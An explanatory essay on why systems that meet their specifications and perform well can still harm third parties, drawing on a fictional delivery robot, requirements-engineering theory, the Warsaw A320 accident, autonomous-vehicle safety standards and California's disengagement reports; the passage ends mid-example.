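# When checking that a system meets its requirements loses sight of the people it can harm

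## Three questions an assurance process can ask

Assurance means producing and judging evidence that a system is fit and safe to use. Manufacturers do much of it before a product goes on sale, and regulators, buyers and outside auditors then rely on the result. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), a rational person or organisation trusts a system only when there is evidence that its benefits far outweigh its risks.

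Assessors can ask three questions about a system: whether it meets its specification, whether it performs well, and whom it hurts. A test team can usually answer the first two by examining the system, its documents and its logs. To answer the third, the team has to look at people, including some who never chose to have anything to do with the system. In practice, people often accept good answers about specification and performance in place of an answer about harm.

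### Does it meet its specification?

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, usually phrased with the word "shall". A specification is the full set of requirements, and verification is checking that the system meets them. For NASA, this means proving by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the product can meet every "shall" statement.

Validation is checking that the requirements are the right ones for the purpose and the place of use. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm with the usual way of remembering how it differs from verification: in verification the engineer asks "am I building the product right?", and in validation "am I building the right product?" The term is also used more loosely. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute,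 defines validation as confirming that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Under that definition, someone could validate a system without asking whether the requirements left anything out.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A company runs a fleet of small wheeled robots that carry parcels along the pavements of a town. The company, the town and all the figures are fictional. Among the requirements are these:

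- The robot shall travel at no more than 6 km/h.
- The robot shall stop when it detects an obstacle ahead, and shall stay still until the way is clear.
- The robot shall wait for the crossing signal at the lowered part of the kerb.
- The robot shall keep its lid locked until the customer enters a code.

Engineers test the robot against each requirement, and it passes every time. Once deployed, it meets someone in a wheelchair coming the other way on a narrow pavement. It detects an obstacle, stops and stays still. A person on foot would step round it, but the gap is too small for the wheelchair user, who has to back up to the last lowered kerb and continue along the road. At the next crossing, another robot waiting for the signal is blocking the ramp the wheelchair user needs to get off the road.

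The robots blocked the way because they followed two of their requirements, not because anything had broken. Stricter verification would only confirm that they do this every time.

Something similar has happened on real pavements. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) covers a runner's video of several robots from the company Coco blocking the way. The incident shows that delivery robots can obstruct a pavement, but not how often they do so or how it affects people who cannot step off the kerb.

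### Does it perform well?

The fictional company also keeps a score, the share of deliveries that arrive on time. Last month its robots made 10,000 deliveries and 9,900 were on time, so the score was 99%. Suppose that on 200 of those trips a robot blocked a wheelchair user. Those parcels arrived as punctually as the rest, so the score would have been the same without the blockages. If 40 wheelchair users live along the routes, each was blocked five times that month on average.

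The score can also favor the worse design. Suppose the engineers teach the robot to reverse and let people past, and the detours make 100 more parcels late. The blockages stop, but the on-time rate falls from 99% to 98%. A manager who had only that number would have a reason to undo the change.

On-time delivery is a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for something hard to measure, in this case the quality of the service. Proxies are unavoidable and many of them work, but problems arise when people use one to answer a question it has little connection with. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, retells a well-known case from American health care. A machine-learning model that helped to allocate care for high-risk patients used the cost of patients' treatment as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients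 spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

The risk lexicon of OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, notes that some regulatory settings use the likelihood of compliance as a proxy for the likelihood of a hazard. An inspector who reasoned this way about the delivery robot, which has a perfect compliance record, would put the likelihood of a hazard close to zero.

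### Whom does it hurt?

Harm, in the broad sense, is injury or other serious loss to people, but standards differ on what it covers. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. It drops the word "physical" before "injury", which appeared in the 1999 edition and remains in Electropedia's *harm* (2013). Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) describes a wider usage that includes discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli thinks assessors should consider these systematically, whether or not they classify them as safety issues.

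Under the ISO/IEC definition, the robot creates a hazard when it blocks the pavement, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, but harm occurs only if a car hits the wheelchair user in the road. Under a wider definition, someone who cannot get to the shops without a detour through traffic has already suffered a serious loss.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. ISO/IEC divide the likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. All three differ from person to person. The wheelchair user is in the road more often than other pedestrians because of the robots, stays there longer each time, and cannot hop back onto the kerb when a car comes. An average over everyone who uses the pavement would hide most of these differences.

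ISO/IEC also set out a procedure for bringing risk down to a tolerable level. The first step is to identify the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and "others affected by the product". The next steps are to identify the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then the hazards, estimate the risk to the people affected, and reduce any risk that is not tolerable. At the first step, the fictional company listed the people who order parcels, the shops that send them and the staff who load the robots, but it left out people who merely share the pavement, including the wheelchair users.

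The safety team works from that list, so it looks for hazards to customers and staff, and finds trapped fingers and battery fires. It writes requirements against both, and the testers verify them. Because the first step left out the wheelchair users, they will appear in no requirement or metric, even if everyone after that step does careful, honest work.

Validation might have caught the mistake, depending on whom the company invited. NASA defines validation by the expectations of "the customer and other stakeholders", which could include passers-by. But it describes the tests as showing how suitable a product is for "typical users", and its outline for a verification and validation plan mentions only the customers' expectations. If the robot company recruits its trial participants from its customer list, it will learn what customers think of the robots but not how the robots affect passers-by.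 Kroll and colleagues think neither verification nor validation generally captures how a complex system will behave in real use, because a specification is only as good as its writers' guesses about the situations the system will meet.

The company could even call its robot safe without lying, because nobody there recognised this hazard. According to ISO/IEC, "safe" means "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", but the public wrongly takes it to mean protected from all hazards.

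### Why reliability is not safety

Reliability, in the definition NIST's framework adopts, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In the same framework, a system is safe if it does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Only the definition of reliability depends on what somebody required of the system.

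A system can be reliable but harmful, like the delivery robot, or unreliable but safe. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) gives the example of a crashed computer system, which has minimal reliability and maximal safety. Similarly, a robot that fails to start and stays in the depot all day delivers nothing and gets in nobody's way. But stopping is not always safe. If the robot breaks down on the lowered kerb, it is both unreliable and harmful, and switching off an aircraft's engines in flight does not make it safe.

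Engineers disagree about how separate reliability and safety are. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a lesson from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." *CSCI 441*, Fort Hays State University course notes based on Ian Sommerville's software engineering textbook, says that reliability is essential for safety but not enough. Both agree that reliability cannot establish safety, which is the point that matters for assurance. Whether reliability is necessary seems to depend on the part. The robot's brakes have to work every time because a failure could injure someone, but its route planner can fail often without hurting anyone, provided that the failure leaves the robot in the depot.

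Most organisations exist for some purpose other than safety, and their employees may pursue that purpose very reliably while compromising safety, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Before the Columbia accident, they note, NASA gave its Space Shuttle employees screensavers counting down to a launch deadline.

People may still confuse safety with reliability partly because reliability is easier to quantify. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) links this confusion to safety having received much less quantitative treatment than risk and reliability. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe (2025) similarly objects that people in the AI field misunderstand safety as the reliability of the model. Kroll and colleagues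 argue that good scores on tests of a model are necessary for responsible design but do not on their own establish that the system around the model is safe.

### Users and third parties

A third party is a person who is affected by a system but neither makes nor uses it. NIST's *Appendix A* similarly distinguishes end users, who interact with an AI system, from affected individuals and communities, who might not.

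The distinction between users and third parties matters because users have ways to make the company notice their problems. A customer whose parcel comes late can complain in the app, ask for a refund or switch to another company, and the company's records will show each of these. The wheelchair user has no account to cancel and may not know whose robot it was. Third parties can write to the council, post a video or sue, but most of what happens to them never reaches the people who run the system.

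Courts have faced this problem with ordinary cars. In 1962 Sandra Elmore's Rambler station wagon veered across a California road and struck Anna Waters's car; the evidence pointed to a drive shaft that had come loose. The manufacturer argued that its strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, did not extend to bystanders such as Waters, who had not bought the Rambler. Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, Peters (1969) held that strict liability did cover bystanders, and that if the law drew any distinction it should favour them where the injury was reasonably foreseeable. Buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker, whereas "the bystander ordinarily has no such opportunities". The ruling would not settle a claim against the robot company, because the Rambler had a defect and the fictional robot works as designed, but its reasoning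 about who needs protection still applies.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has put figures on a similar idea. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* suggests that workers should normally have to tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public exposed to a risk for the sake of society at large, the limit is 1 in 10,000. These are guidelines, and HSE says they rarely decide a case because most industries do much better. But HSE still publishes the document as the approach its inspectors use, and applying such limits requires first asking who bears the risk and whether they accepted it.

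### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far real assurance work loses sight of third parties, but none covers all three questions. Engineering theory explains how a system can meet its requirements and still do harm, but not how often this happens. The fullest records are on driverless cars. California collected counts of disengagements, times when a test car's self-driving mode was switched off because of a fault or a safety concern. Crash rates come closer to measuring harm than these counts do. Crash investigations examine single cases in depth, and city incident records include harm without a collision, such as a blocked fire engine.

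Much of the evidence on AI models concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers have used statistics to study what the scores measure, and have reviewed what AI evaluations leave out. Others have studied how checkers behave in certification and audit. A smaller number of trials have tested methods in which engineers start from the harm and work back to the requirements.

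## Why a system can meet its specification and still hurt people

"Four dark corners of requirements engineering", a 1997 paper by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, sets out what engineers have to show before they can claim that a machine will do its job. It also explains how a machine can meet its specification exactly and still hurt people. Zave sums up the paper's lesson by saying that in requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

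### What engineers have to show

The environment is the part of the world in which the machine will work. In the lift example from *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), the machine is the computer that controls the lift, and the environment is everything around it, including the floors, motor, doors and passengers. The customer wants the lift to come to a floor when someone presses the button there.

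The computer can only switch the lift's motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so the car's movement also depends on how the equipment behaves. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the computer switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

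The reasoning uses three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. The lift comes to the floor where someone pressed the button.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine must do with the signals it can send and receive. The computer switches off the motor when the sensor comes on.
- The domain assumptions, K, describe what is true of the world whatever the machine does. The car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops.

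This use of "requirement" is narrower than usual. Many "shall" statements in engineering documents, such as the rule that the delivery robot shall stop when it detects an obstacle, belong in S because they describe the machine's behaviour. R describes the result somebody wants from that behaviour.

Zave and Jackson's relation connects the three:

S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and K, with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson writes E, for environment, instead of K.) If the engineers need some other fact about the world to derive R, they have to add it to K, where others can check it.

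K has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which may differ from the world the engineers studied. Jackson notes that such changes can be very hard to predict, with traffic patterns and human habits as notorious examples. A survey of a town's pavements before delivery robots arrive would not show how people move once robots are in the way.

### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is that the machine does not meet its specification, S. For example, a delivery robot's obstacle sensor might break, causing the robot to drive into someone's leg. Engineers can look for such faults by testing the robot against S.

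K may also be false. In that case the robot meets S, but without the result the engineers expected. Jackson mentions the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve, so it was reliable only as long as the valve responded to the current.

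Finally, R may leave out a harm to someone. The system can then hurt that person even if S and K are correct and the proof that they lead to R is valid.

Testing against S finds only the first of these failures. In *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter based largely on Jackson's ideas, Easterbrook (2004) says verification also involves checking that S would satisfy R if K were true. Engineers usually do this check by hand, Easterbrook says, if they do it at all. It can expose bad reasoning, but it takes K and R as given. Easterbrook treats whether the engineers have found all the relevant requirements and understood the relevant facts about the world as a question for validation. Two competent people can disagree about the answer, and neither can be sure that nothing is missing.

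The delivery robot shows how a missing requirement can hide a false assumption. If the company had written down a requirement not to obstruct other people, its engineers would have had to explain how a robot that stops in front of people meets it. They would have needed an assumption such as "anyone who meets a stationary robot can step round it", and a colleague who knew a wheelchair user could have objected. Without the requirement, nobody had a reason to write the assumption down, so the colleague had nothing to object to.

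Zave and Jackson's relation doesn't require R to mention everyone the system might affect. Jackson calls R a "customer requirement", and the customers in the examples want lifts that come when called and theatre seats that aren't double-booked. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of definitions for students taken from the 1997 paper, describes the environment as "the portion of the real world relevant to the software development project". Somebody has to decide who is relevant, and the relation doesn't specify how.

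The machine may also be unable to detect the harm. Jackson points out that when a passenger gives up waiting for the lift and walks away, the computer receives no signal. Similarly, the delivery robot's sensors register an obstacle and then a clear path, whether the wheelchair user squeezed past or turned back to find a lowered kerb.

### The Warsaw landing

Easterbrook borrows an example from Jackson to show how correct software can fail to meet a requirement when an assumption is false. After landing, an aircraft can slow down with reverse thrust, which directs the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust is especially dangerous in flight, so the requirement, R, is that it be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and at no other time. The software cannot directly sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, so under the specification, S, it enables reverse thrust if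 and only if sensors on the wheels are sending pulses. The assumptions, K, are that the sensors pulse if and only if the wheels are turning, and that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

If an aircraft touches down lightly on a wet runway, its wheels may not turn, contrary to the assumption in K. The software then keeps reverse thrust off, as specified, when the pilots need it. Easterbrook's real example is Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993.

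The official findings support the general point, but the mechanism was different. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the A320's reversers deployed only when the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, whether or not the wheels were turning. This took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each gear. The assumption in K was therefore that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both gears.

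The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and were flying about 20 knots faster than the recommended landing speed for the aircraft's weight. They also had a strong tailwind, and they banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the pilots selected full reverse thrust about four seconds later. But the system did not release the reversers or the ground spoilers, wing panels that help the aircraft brake, until the left shock absorber had compressed enough. That happened nine seconds after the first contact, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway. The crew could not override the system.

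The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died, and 51 of the other 68 people on board had serious injuries.

The wheel sensors in the textbook version would probably not have helped. The spoilers could also deploy when wheel speed exceeded 72 knots on both main landing gears, but this did not make them deploy earlier. The runway was covered in water, and the investigators thought the tyres had probably been sliding on it from the start.

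The effect of the nine-second delay is harder to judge. The aircraft covered 755 metres in that time, and the investigators calculated that, at its average rate of braking, it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. The delay may not have been decisive, though, because earlier braking would have saved less than the full 755 metres while the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight and the wheels had little grip. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, an annotated selection, summarises the investigators' calculations as showing that the aircraft needed more runway than it had.

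The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. The investigators added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes, and that the operating manual had too little information about how much runway a faster landing needs. So the accident is good evidence that software can follow its specification and still fail to do what people need because of a false assumption. It does not show that the false assumption alone would have caused the crash. It also does not show that anyone forgot third parties, because the people who died were on the aircraft.

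The lockout was a safety measure. Engineers had considered the harm reverse thrust could cause in flight and designed the system to prevent it, but the same rule kept the crew from using the brakes on the ground. The investigators recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. An override could have helped in Warsaw, but it would also have let crews deploy the reversers in the air.

### When safety means doing what was intended

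An AI company could make the same kind of mistake as the robot company by defining safety as the system doing what its makers intend. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that much of the AI community defines safety this way, and that this allows developers to avoid responsibility for it.

Khlaaf argues that "value alignment", which means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values, is one kind of system requirement. System requirements translate what stakeholders intend or need into things the system must do, and those intentions and needs are subjective human values. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings. A system can cause harm even when it does what its makers intended, as well as when it fails to.

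Khlaaf illustrates the difference with two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car shall get into the appropriate lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

An example with invented numbers shows what the second requirement adds. Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 30 km/h and needs to move in front of a car doing 50 km/h. The driver behind has to slow down by 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second, before the gap closes. If the gap is 10 metres, the driver has to brake at about 1.5 metres per second squared, ignoring reaction time, so the lane change is allowed. If the gap is 5 metres, the driver has to brake at about 3.1 metres per second squared, so the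 self-driving car has to wait. Both lane changes would put the car in the lane it needs for its turn, so a tester who checked only the system requirement would pass both.

The system requirement specifies where the self-driving car should end up, while the safety requirement limits what it may do to someone else on the way. To check the safety requirement, a tester has to measure the other driver's braking as well as the car's position. As worded, the safety requirement still protects some people less than others. It doesn't cover a driver who is slightly over the speed limit, and braking that barely troubles a car driver might knock over a standing passenger on a bus.

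Khlaaf argues that even developers who specify values meant to prevent harm still need to assess the risks and oversee the system. Well-intentioned specifications can have harmful effects that nobody has explored, especially in systems as complex and widely used as AI. Alignment researchers could object that human values surely include not hurting bystanders, so an AI system that really shared them would be safe. Khlaaf anticipates this objection, and the reply seems right. The delivery robot's designers probably shared the ordinary view that robots should not push wheelchair users into traffic, but they had not noticed that theirs would.

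The claim about what AI developers do has less support. Khlaaf's position paper quotes definitions from AI research and compares them with those in safety engineering. It does not measure how many developers rely on the narrower definitions, or whether those who do also do less risk assessment.

### Which losses the vehicle standards count

Definitions have more direct consequences when a company has to follow them. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that three standards that apply to self-driving cars define safety too narrowly for vehicles without a human driver.

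The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which covers functional safety, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts". Its definitions of harm and hazard make its scope much narrower. Harm means physical injury or damage to persons, and a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behavior", which means a failure or a behaviour that the designers did not intend. The standard therefore deals mainly with cars that depart from their design. Koopman and Widen say it implicitly assumes that a car will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

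ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills part of this gap by also covering hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or the technology has limits, such as a sensor that cannot see behind a parked lorry. In Zave and Jackson's terms, engineers who follow it have to look for mistakes in K and omissions in R as well as failures to meet S. But it keeps the definitions of safety and risk from ISO 26262, so the losses that count are still injuries to people. Koopman and Widen find that it generally assumes these injuries will come from crashes. It also assumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before release.

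UL 4600, a standard specifically for autonomous vehicles, counts more kinds of loss, including damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. It applies the test of acceptable risk to the whole vehicle and strongly recommends adding up the separate risks. The developer has to argue in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. But UL 4600 defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, so the people who write it have some freedom to decide what it has to show. In practice, the standard limits this freedom with long lists of things to consider.

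The definitions matter when a driverless car blocks a fire engine. Suppose the car meets a situation it cannot handle and stops in its lane, as its designers intended, to avoid a crash. The table gives a reading of each definition for this case, along with the replacement that Koopman and Widen propose.

| Definition | Losses that count | Does the blocked fire engine count? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Physical injury or damage to persons from a malfunction | No, because the car stopped as intended |
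| ISO 21448 | The same injuries, but also from gaps in the specification or limits of the technology | Only as a possible cause of injury |
| UL 4600 | Injury to people or animals, and damage to property or the environment | As a possible cause of any of these losses, if the safety case deals with it |
| Koopman and Widen | All of these, plus damage to the vehicle itself and wider costs to society | Yes, even if nobody is injured |

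A company that followed only ISO 26262 could therefore do all its hazard analysis properly without considering the fire crew or the people waiting for them.

### A wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints that stakeholders place on the system. One constraint would normally be that the overall risk is low enough. Others could protect particular groups, require the car to obey traffic law or rule out certain patterns of harm. The stakeholders would include people other than the designers, and a loss would count regardless of who was to blame.

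Koopman and Widen give the hypothetical example of a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. The technology would cut the total to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. A company that looked only at the total would call this a great success, whereas a constraint on the risk to pedestrians would rule it out. Koopman and Widen's definition does not specify which constraint to adopt, but it lets people who represent pedestrians ask for one.

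Koopman and Widen also change what the developer has to promise about operating conditions. Existing definitions tend to limit a safety claim to the conditions engineers designed the system for. With an ordinary car or aircraft, a person can decide not to set off in a storm. A driverless car has to recognise for itself when conditions exceed its limits and respond reasonably. Koopman and Widen therefore drop the phrase about a given environment from the definition of a safety case. A developer could no longer answer a complaint about a car stranded in a flood by saying the car was not meant for floods.

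The proposal covers many of the people whom the narrower definitions leave out, but Koopman and Widen note that their definition implicitly requires developers to identify the stakeholders whom losses might affect. If the robot company had adopted the definition but listed the same stakeholders as before, it would still have left out the wheelchair users.

Safety can also be defined so broadly that nobody can finish assessing it. One of Koopman and Widen's examples of a safety problem is robotaxis drawing passengers away from public transport, which is safer per journey and might then lose funding. People could die as a result, but an engineer working on a car's brakes can do nothing about it. Koopman and Widen accept that designers can't reasonably be expected to assess every such risk in advance, and they would let standards such as ISO 26262 keep narrower terms if these didn't hinder companies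 from using the wider ones.

A narrower definition helps engineers by giving them a task they can finish. It becomes a problem when the company treats finishing that task as the end of its responsibility. Habli suggests that assessors should consider wider harms systematically, whether or not they call them safety issues, which would avoid some of the argument about words. But Koopman and Widen have a good reason to care about the words. Companies that mainly want to comply have an incentive to choose the cheapest reading of a standard, so they are unlikely to adopt a broader interpretation than the standard requires.

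### Can engineers write harm into the specification?

One reply is that engineers should add the missing harms to the requirements. If the robot company had written "the robot shall not block anyone's way", its testers could have checked that requirement. Khlaaf's own safety requirement is an ordinary "shall" statement, which testers can verify like any other. Jackson, too, counts safety properties among the requirements, as long as engineers can state them precisely in terms of what the system does.

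Engineers can sometimes guard against a harm even when they cannot predict it in detail. Working out every way a driverless car might delay an emergency service would be a huge task. Koopman and Widen suggest a simpler rule, which is that the car must pull out of the travel lanes when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software calculates. The rule protects the fire engine's passage without requiring anyone to estimate the harm a minute's delay would cause.

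A proposal known as "guaranteed safe AI" takes the idea much further. It would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that can prove that an AI system will meet the specification if the model is accurate. These parts correspond closely to Zave and Jackson's relation. The model is K, the acceptable effects are R, and the verifier proves that R follows.

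Engineers can verify more than performance. At least in principle, they can also verify that a system avoids a harm, if they can describe that harm precisely. This may be difficult in practice for machine learning. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and wrote in 2023 that many of the methods for establishing confidence in ordinary software did not carry over to machine learning. Better methods of proof could solve these problems.

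Proofs would not solve the problems with K, the description of the world, and R, the requirements. A proof that a system is safe in a model of the world applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Jackson argues similarly that, for ordinary software, the world is too informal to describe exactly, and a claim that the system will meet its requirements cannot be more accurate than the description. In Warsaw, a perfect proof that the reversers would deploy only when both shock absorbers were compressed would not have stopped the aircraft any sooner.

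A proof also covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. Some harms are hard to state in advance because they appear only in a pattern of events. A single stalled robotaxi may be a minor nuisance, but if robotaxis keep stalling in the same poor neighbourhood, the people who live there have a more serious complaint. Other harms depend on requirements that do not exist yet, such as those that courts will set in future cases.

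Rare hazards are another problem because, as Koopman and Widen describe, a great many of them could together make up a large share of the risk. Suppose there are 10,000 such hazards and a fleet meets each of them once every 100 million kilometres on average. The fleet would then meet one of them every 10,000 kilometres on average. Engineers could find and remove 1,000 of the hazards and still leave 90% of the risk.

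Engineers can and should account for a harm in the specification once they know about it. To discover harms they don't yet know about, they need to learn from what happens after the system is in use. UL 4600 already calls for developers to track measures of safety in the field and use them to correct the design, and Koopman and Widen would make such feedback part of the definition of safety engineering. This feedback can reveal harm to people the specification left out only if the company's records include what happens to them.

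## What California's disengagement reports measured

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, the times when the self-driving mode was switched off. The reports described the software and the test driver in far more detail than they described anyone outside the car. Journalists, campaigners and researchers still used them to judge how good, and by implication how safe, each company's cars were.

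### What companies had to report

In 2012, California's legislature opened public roads to tests of self-driving cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first testing rules in 2014 and began allowing cars without a driver in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's hearing briefing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

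The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as the self-driving mode going off for either of two reasons. One was that "a failure of the autonomous technology" had been detected. The other was that safe operation required the test driver to switch the mode off and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle" or, in a car without a driver, that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the mode to be switched off.

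Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and who or what had initiated it. The company also explained the cause in plain language, mentioning factors such as weather, roadworks or a collision, and listed how many miles each car had driven in self-driving mode each month.

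A company could mention a pedestrian in its explanation, but the rule did not require it to say whether anyone had been in danger. The DMV also did not set categories for the causes, so researchers had to invent their own, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) points out. The reports for 2015 to 2017 included the test driver's reaction time, measured from the car's warning to the moment the driver took control.

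A lot of driving was exempt from the disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the press release for the last set of reports, says the reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. They also left out deployed fleets, which are cars that a company operates commercially under a separate permit.

The last exemption came to cover many miles. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's briefing. In the three reporting years that cover this period, all the companies in California together reported fewer than 25 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) for the first two years and the DMV's press releases for 2025. More than half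 of Waymo's miles must therefore have been left out of the disengagement reports. These included the paid rides, in which members of the public encountered the cars with no test driver to step in.

### From test log to league table

Anyone could turn the reports into a score by dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements. The table does this for three companies in the year to November 2025. The counts come from the DMV's data, as reported by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Dividing 1,000 by a rate per 1,000 miles gives the miles per disengagement.

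| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 | 646 |

The trade press used such figures to rank companies, in the language of sport. Covering the 2017 reports, The Robot Report put Waymo first and Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, second, with everyone else in "the minor leagues". In the same publication, Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, called Waymo and Cruise the "leaders in the clubhouse", at 29,944.69 and 28,520.34 miles per disengagement. Reddit users and other volunteers compiled their own summaries, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), which called disengagements a "messy statistic". Waymo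 itself announced in a blog post that year that its score had improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement.

The DMV said repeatedly that using the reports to rank companies was a misuse. In its 2026 press release, it said the reports give insight into each permit holder's activities and are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But every year it published the two numbers needed to rank the companies, for all of them at once.

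Some readers also misunderstood what an average means. Consumer Watchdog wrote in a headline that Nuro, which was due to supply the technology for Uber's robotaxis, could not go 700 miles without human intervention. Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements, but some gaps would have been much longer and others much shorter. If the disengagements came at random, about a third of 700-mile stretches would have passed without one.

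### Why the scores were not comparable

Companies counted disengagements differently. In 2016 Bosch reported one every 0.7 miles, while Waymo reported 124 in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,100 miles. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, warns against concluding that Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer. Waymo's test drivers took over many thousands of times a year. The company simulated what the car would have done without the driver's intervention, and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe.

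Waymo's method had some basis in the rule, which covered only takeovers that safety required. But the rule did not specify how to identify those takeovers, and another company could reasonably have counted every takeover that felt necessary at the time. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concludes that the requirement was too imprecise for companies to report safety-relevant disengagements uniformly.

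Companies also tested on different roads. Claims Journal noted in its coverage of the 2019 reports that test drivers usually intervene less on highways than in crowded cities. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco. A company could have improved its score by moving its cars to easier roads. Tesla got the best possible score that year by reporting no disengagements on a single 12-mile drive.

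Even so, some researchers have tried to estimate accident rates from disengagement rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats one disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. This in effect assumes that between one in 50 and one in 12.5 disengagements would have ended in an accident. The true proportion depends on which disengagements the company counts. Waymo calculated that in nine of the disengagements it reported for 2016, the car would have hit an obstacle or another road user if the driver had done nothing. That is one in 14 of the reported disengagements, but a far smaller share of all the times its drivers took over.

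Counting accidents doesn't solve the problem. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier study that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. A low accident count could mean that most disengagements were harmless, or that the test drivers were good at preventing crashes.

### Two fleets with the same score

The score leaves out differences between companies. For example, if two companies each drive 100,000 test miles in a year and report ten disengagements, both score 10,000 miles per disengagement.

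All ten of Fleet A's disengagements are software timeouts. The program that plans the car's path takes too long to respond, so the car hands control to the test driver on a clear road, and nobody is in danger. Fleet B has eight such timeouts. In its other two disengagements, the car fails to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing, and the test driver brakes just in time.

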